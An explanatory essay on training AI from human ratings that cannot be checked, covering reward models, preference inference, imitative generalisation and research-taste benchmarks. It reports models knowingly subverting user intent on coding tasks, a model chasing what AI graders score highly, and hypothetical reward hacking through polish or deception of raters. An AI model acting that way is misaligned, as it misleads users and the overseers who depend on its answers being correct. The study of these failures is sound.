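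Their result suggests a possible experiment. Agents could learn to choose between two doors, with the reward behind the door that is connected to the start by a chain of 30 links on a map. The correct door would also be green in 98% of the training levels. In Ye and colleagues' analysis, two layers can follow 9 links and four layers can follow 81, so only the four-layer network could work out the correct door from the map. If both networks trained on the same levels, and only the two-layer one went through green doors that led nowhere, its inability to follow the chain would be a plausible cause. Extra layers might also change which cue a network learns first, so the experiment could be repeated with chains of five links, which both networks can follow, to see whether the difference disappears.

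## Training on human judgments of answers people cannot check

An experimenter who trains an agent in a maze knows which door is correct and can reward the agent for going through it. But a company that trains a language model to answer medical or legal questions often has nobody who can check every answer, so it pays people to rate them. The ideal function would measure whether an answer is correct and useful, but the labels only record whether it looked good to a rater who had perhaps ten minutes to read it.

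### From ratings to rewards

Reinforcement learning needs scores for far more answers than people have time to read. Companies therefore train a second network, called a *reward model*, to predict the ratings. AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* describes this as amortizing the cost of human labelling. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The language model writes two answers, $a$ and $b$, to the same question.
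2. A rater chooses the better one.
3. Training adjusts the reward model's scores, $r$, to predict the raters' choices. The probability that a rater chooses $a$ is $1/(1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))})$.
4. Reinforcement learning changes the language model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often.

If 65% of raters choose $a$ over $b$, the loss is lowest when $a$ scores 0.62 higher than $b$. The reward model is therefore trained to match how often raters choose each answer, mistakes included, just as the model that copied the dispatcher was trained to match the dispatcher's choices.

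The arithmetic is simpler if raters approve or reject one answer at a time. Suppose they approve every answer in which they find no error, and that they catch 60% of wrong answers that are plainly written but only 30% of those that are polished. If a share $e$ of the answers in some style are wrong and raters catch a share $d$ of those, they approve a share $1-de$ of the answers in that style. A perfectly fitted reward model gives answers in that style the same average score.

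Now suppose the language model can put its effort either into checking its work or into presentation:

| | Plain, checked answers | Polished answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 20% | 30% |
| Errors that raters catch | 60% | 30% |
| Approved by raters | 88% | 91% |
| Wrong, among approved answers | 9% | 23% |

Reinforcement learning would favour the polished answers as long as fewer than 40% of them were wrong, because raters caught errors at different rates in the two styles. If raters caught 30% of errors in both styles, they would approve 94% of the plain answers and 91% of the polished ones, so training would favour the more accurate plain style even though raters missed most errors.

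For a fixed error rate $e$, polish raises approval by $0.3e$. That is 1.5 percentage points on questions the model gets wrong 5% of the time, and 24 points on questions it gets wrong 80% of the time. A model that always found the correct answer would gain nothing from polish, so the reward for polish is greatest on the questions whose correct answers are hardest to compute.

More ratings of the same kind would not change these averages, and a majority vote would make them worse. If five raters judge each answer independently, a majority catches 68% of plain errors but only 16% of polished ones. If one objection were enough to reject an answer, the five raters would catch 99% of plain errors and 83% of polished ones, which would put the plain answers ahead again. But if each rater also objects to 10% of correct answers, this rule would reject 41% of correct answers. Real raters are also unlikely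 to err independently, since an error that is hard for one of them to see is probably hard for the others too.

### Raters' heuristics and the reward model's own shortcuts

The reward model in this example fits its labels perfectly, but a reward model can also add errors of its own. Suppose that the long answers in the rated data covered more of the question, so raters approved 80% of long answers and 60% of short ones. A reward model might learn to predict approval from word count. The language model would then learn to pad its short answers, and the reward model would predict 80% approval for them while raters still approved only 60%.

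The reward model uses length as a shortcut here. The company can detect this by asking raters to judge some padded answers, and correct it by adding those ratings to the training data. The same test would not reveal a problem with the polished answers, because the reward model predicts that raters will approve 91% of them, and they do. To discover whether raters are approving wrong answers, someone has to find out which answers are correct, for instance by giving a few raters a week and a laboratory to check them.

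AISI makes the same distinction between label error caused by the limits of human judgment and generalization error in the reward model. It suggests two ways to model label error. The rater may see only part of the relevant information, or may have too little time compared with the model. Only the lack of time is a computational limit. A rater who sees a summary of a program's test results, but not the program, could miss a serious bug however long they thought about it.

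The distinction between what people approve and what they want also applies to ordinary concepts. *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions*, a blog post, gives the example of a person deciding whether objects are trees. A good enough fake fools the person, so a model that predicts the person's answers has to call the fake a tree. The person might correct the mistake after studying biology, and one could define the ideal concept as whatever they would conclude after unlimited study. But that process might take extremely long or never settle on an answer, and the ideal concept is less useful for predicting what the person will call a tree today.

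A commenter on the post objected that a model trained with live human feedback would have to learn how words correspond to real things. The post's author replied that the feedback still comes from a person who can be fooled, for example if the model cuts down a tree and replaces it with a papier-mâché one. The author is more hopeful that a model might need a concept of real trees to predict the world well, and that with good enough supervision, using that concept might take less computation than imitating the person. This seems more likely for trees than for concepts that people understand poorly.

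The post also discusses an argument by the researcher Collin Burns that truth may have a fairly short description, since a list of correct answers to questions beyond human ability would be enough to distinguish "true" from "what people believe". The post accepts that such a description may exist, but notes that applying it could take an enormous amount of computation. Training a network to give true answers could then be very hard, even if a few lines of text specify what "true" means.

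Developers correct some of the failures they notice. AISI cites work by METR, an evaluation group, and others showing that recent models knowingly subverted what users wanted on coding tasks. Developers respond by repairing the training environments that rewarded this behaviour, but AISI expects the failures that are harder to catch to remain. Replacing human raters with AI graders does not remove the problem either. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reports an impression, not a measurement, that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra "seems very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly", which may not match the user's intent.

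### Separating goals from planning errors

If people's choices contain systematic mistakes, a system might do better by inferring what they want and pursuing that. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from behaviour, usually by assuming that people act optimally apart from random noise. In *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) examine what a system can infer without assuming anything about how people plan.

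Mindermann and Armstrong describe a person by a reward function $R$, which gives the value of every action in every situation, and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy $\pi$, the person's action in every situation, and looks for pairs with $p(R)=\pi$. The observer is assumed to know $\pi$ perfectly, so further observation cannot help.

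Any reward function is compatible with any policy $\pi$, because the planner could ignore the reward and always produce $\pi$. Suppose a dispatcher sends her vans around the north bridge. She may want short routes and wrongly believe that the bridge is closed, or she may dislike the bridge and plan perfectly. A model would drop the detour if it inferred the mistaken belief, but keep it if it inferred the dislike.

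One might hope that the sensible explanation is also the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair, and find three absurd explanations that are about as short as any can be:

| Planner | Reward function | What it would mean for the dispatcher |
|---|---|---|
| Produces $\pi$ whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | She wants nothing |
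| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for what she does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly the routes she writes, detours included |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for what she does, 0 for anything else | She hates her routes and always picks the worst option |

Suppose a sensible explanation of the dispatcher's behaviour takes 8,000 bits. Running its planner on its reward function reproduces her policy, so a program of little more than 8,000 bits can describe the policy too. Each explanation in the table needs only that description and a few extra instructions. No sensible explanation can therefore be much shorter than the absurd ones, and Mindermann and Armstrong argue that sensible ones are longer.

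Reversing both the goal and the skill in the sensible explanation gives another explanation of nearly the same length. In this one, the dispatcher wants the longest possible routes and is as bad at finding them as she is good at finding short ones. A system that took its goal from this explanation and planned well would send the vans on enormous detours.

These results depend on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible pair has a one-character name. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that the results hold in any reasonable language, meaning one where operations such as "take the largest" or "reverse the sign" need only short programs. They also extend the results to measures of simplicity that count computing time.

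A system that cannot rule out any reward function can do very badly. Suppose it must press one of two buttons, one worth 1 point and the other −1, without knowing which is which. If it tosses a coin, it scores on average 1 point less than it would by pressing the right button. This is half the largest possible loss, and any other strategy risks losing more. A theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which Mindermann and Armstrong apply, shows that every policy loses at least half of the maximum under some reward function.

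### What modest assumptions can recover

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about people's goals or planning that observation alone cannot supply. They do not regard the problem as hopeless, because people often agree about when someone else is acting irrationally and so must already share such assumptions. Evans and colleagues had earlier assumed that people may have particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred the biases and preferences together.

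Suppose the company makes only a weak assumption, that the dispatcher plans nearly perfectly with six stops and makes more mistakes as the number of stops grows. If her six-stop routes are almost always the shortest, she must want short routes, and the extra kilometres on sixty-stop mornings count as mistakes. This rules out the explanations in which she wants nothing, wants long routes or wants exactly the routes she writes.

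But the assumption fails for the bridge. She also avoids it when she has six stops, so the company would conclude that she dislikes it. Her mistake comes from thinking the bridge is still closed, not from the amount of planning. The company would need to make a further assumption about her beliefs, or tell her that the bridge has reopened and see what she does.

Resource-rational analysis, which derives people's heuristics from their cognitive limits, could supply more detailed assumptions about planning. Mindermann and Armstrong mention this approach but consider it extremely difficult in practice. They also object that treating biases as optimal for ancestral environments assumes that people's goals roughly amount to reproductive fitness.

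### Judging the background assumptions instead

Even correct labels cover only the questions that people can answer. A network trained on those questions extrapolates to others according to its own inductive bias, and may not extrapolate as a well-informed person would. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed having people judge the assumptions behind the extrapolation. Beth Barnes worked on the idea with him at OpenAI and explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021).

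Her example is a set of labelled dog photographs, $D$, in which every husky stands on snow. The photographs that need labels, $D'$, include huskies on grass. The rules "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" and "a photo with many white pixels in its bottom half shows a husky" fit $D$ equally well, and a network may learn either. The human labellers cannot name the breeds, but they know enough about dogs and categories to find the first rule much more plausible.

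The method looks for a set of written instructions, $z$, that people find plausible and that leads them to the known labels:

$$z^*=\arg\max_z\Big[\log P(z)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log P(y\mid x,z)\Big].$$

Here $P(z)$ is the probability a person assigns to the instructions $z$ being true, and $P(y\mid x,z)$ is the probability a person assigns to label $y$ for photo $x$ if they are true. People cannot make these judgments for every candidate $z$, so one network learns to predict $P(z)$ and another learns to predict $P(y\mid x,z)$. People then use $z^*$ to label a random sample of $D'$, and a final network trains on their labels. This network labels only photos of the kind it trained on, so it does not have to extrapolate from snow to grass.

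If people consider the wolf rule 100,000 times as probable as the snow rule, its first term is larger by 11.5. This gives the wolf rule the higher total when both rules fit $D$ equally well. But this advantage stays fixed, while the second term grows with the data. With 1,000 photographs, the snow rule would match the wolf rule's total if it raised the typical probability of the correct label from 95% to 96.1%, which it might do if snow is easier to recognize than a breed. Better instructions would describe the dog and mention that the huskies in $D$ happen to be on snow.

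Barnes calls the method a research proposal, with several steps unsolved:

- **Finding $z^*$.** Gradient descent cannot adjust a text word by word in the way that it adjusts weights. People might propose candidate instructions, and a network could learn to imitate their proposals, but this may still be much harder than training an ordinary classifier.
- **Putting the knowledge into words.** Experts recognize breeds partly by unconscious pattern recognition. A full account of what a vision network has learned would be extremely long, and it is unclear what instructions could teach a person to predict how proteins fold.
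- **Using a long $z$.** A person may not have time to read all of it. Barnes suggests letting AI systems find the relevant parts or debate them, but those methods have open problems too.

$z$ could be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "neuron 327 indicates dog ears", instead of text alone. People could then use the network without following every calculation. The notes have to be true, but a network with a snow detector mislabelled as a husky detector could still fit $D$ perfectly. Barnes hopes that people would give such a note a low probability when they saw the supposed husky detector respond to snow without any sign of ears, a tail or fluffy fur.

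The proposal addresses ambiguous data but does not reduce the computation needed to find the answers. For example, the rules of chess are short and plausible, but a person who accepts them still cannot work out the best move. People also have to rate the plausibility of $z$, so well-written but wrong instructions could mislead them just as polished answers can.

### Research proposals as a test case

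It is very hard to check which research project will turn out to be useful. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well people and AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts that each described a problem. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each prompt. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The schedule allowed about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion.

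At first, when one researcher preferred a proposal to another for the same prompt, a second researcher had the same preference only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues analysed the discussions to find out why. Misread proposals accounted for 17% of the disagreements and unfamiliarity with earlier work for 9%, both of which are labelling errors. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize. Barnes would have people state and judge background assumptions of this kind. A further 21% came from weighting importance, novelty and feasibility differently, where there may be no correct answer.

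To get more reliable labels, Baig and colleagues kept only judgments that a researcher made with strong confidence after the discussion. Agreement with researchers outside that discussion then rose to 68%. The filter assumes that people judge better when they are confident and have heard an objection, so the result supports the idea that modest assumptions about people can help. But agreement is only indirect evidence of accuracy, because researchers who share a mistaken belief will also agree.

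The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would match 77% of the labels, based on comparing the labels with scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. A stricter comparison, using only pairs that another researcher had scored in full, gave 83% but covered 50 pairs.

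A perfect judge would not match every label either. Suppose each pair has a correct answer, and that the labels and the other researchers are equally accurate and err independently. Agreement of 77% then means that each is right about 87% of the time, so a perfect judge would match the labels that often. A model that matched every label would also have learned the researchers' mistakes.

The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched 60%, and the others were within the range that guessing could produce. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. If all 19 models had guessed independently, there would be about a 40% chance that the best reached 60%. Fable 5 probably did better than guessing, since its score rose from 48% to 60% as it used more reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it scored the proposals one at a time.

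The models' errors were partly systematic. Reversing the order of two proposals changed the probability a model gave to one of them by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, although the researchers had advised against this in the rubric included in the models' instructions. When both proposals came from the same prompt, 42% of the models' written justifications relied on the prompt, compared with 5% when the prompts differed.

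Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs from different prompts. Its overall score implies that it got only about 4 of the other 18 right, while guessing would get 9. Removing the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. The effect resembles a shortcut. The models may have learned to rely on whether a text answers the question because that is a reasonable sign of quality in most writing.

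Examples of the researchers' judgments helped some models but not others. Baig and colleagues found that models given examples often used simple rules, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher tended to like. Such a rule may predict that researcher's scores without indicating which proposal is better.

Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on TASTE, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

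*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by six models with papers that researchers in the same fields later published. In a blinded review, experts found that the models' proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. One would expect this pattern if training had rewarded what readers can see quickly, but the experts estimated success before anyone had tried the models' ideas.

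Those judgments can be unreliable. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) cites research showing that people's and models' preferences between ideas often reverse once someone has carried them out. Its benchmark therefore uses what happened later in the task to label which of two directions was better. A model trained on such labels gave advice that raised another agent's success rate from 14.6% to 33.7%. For much of AI safety research, though, nobody can observe the outcome yet, because the proposals concern the behaviour of AI systems that do not exist.
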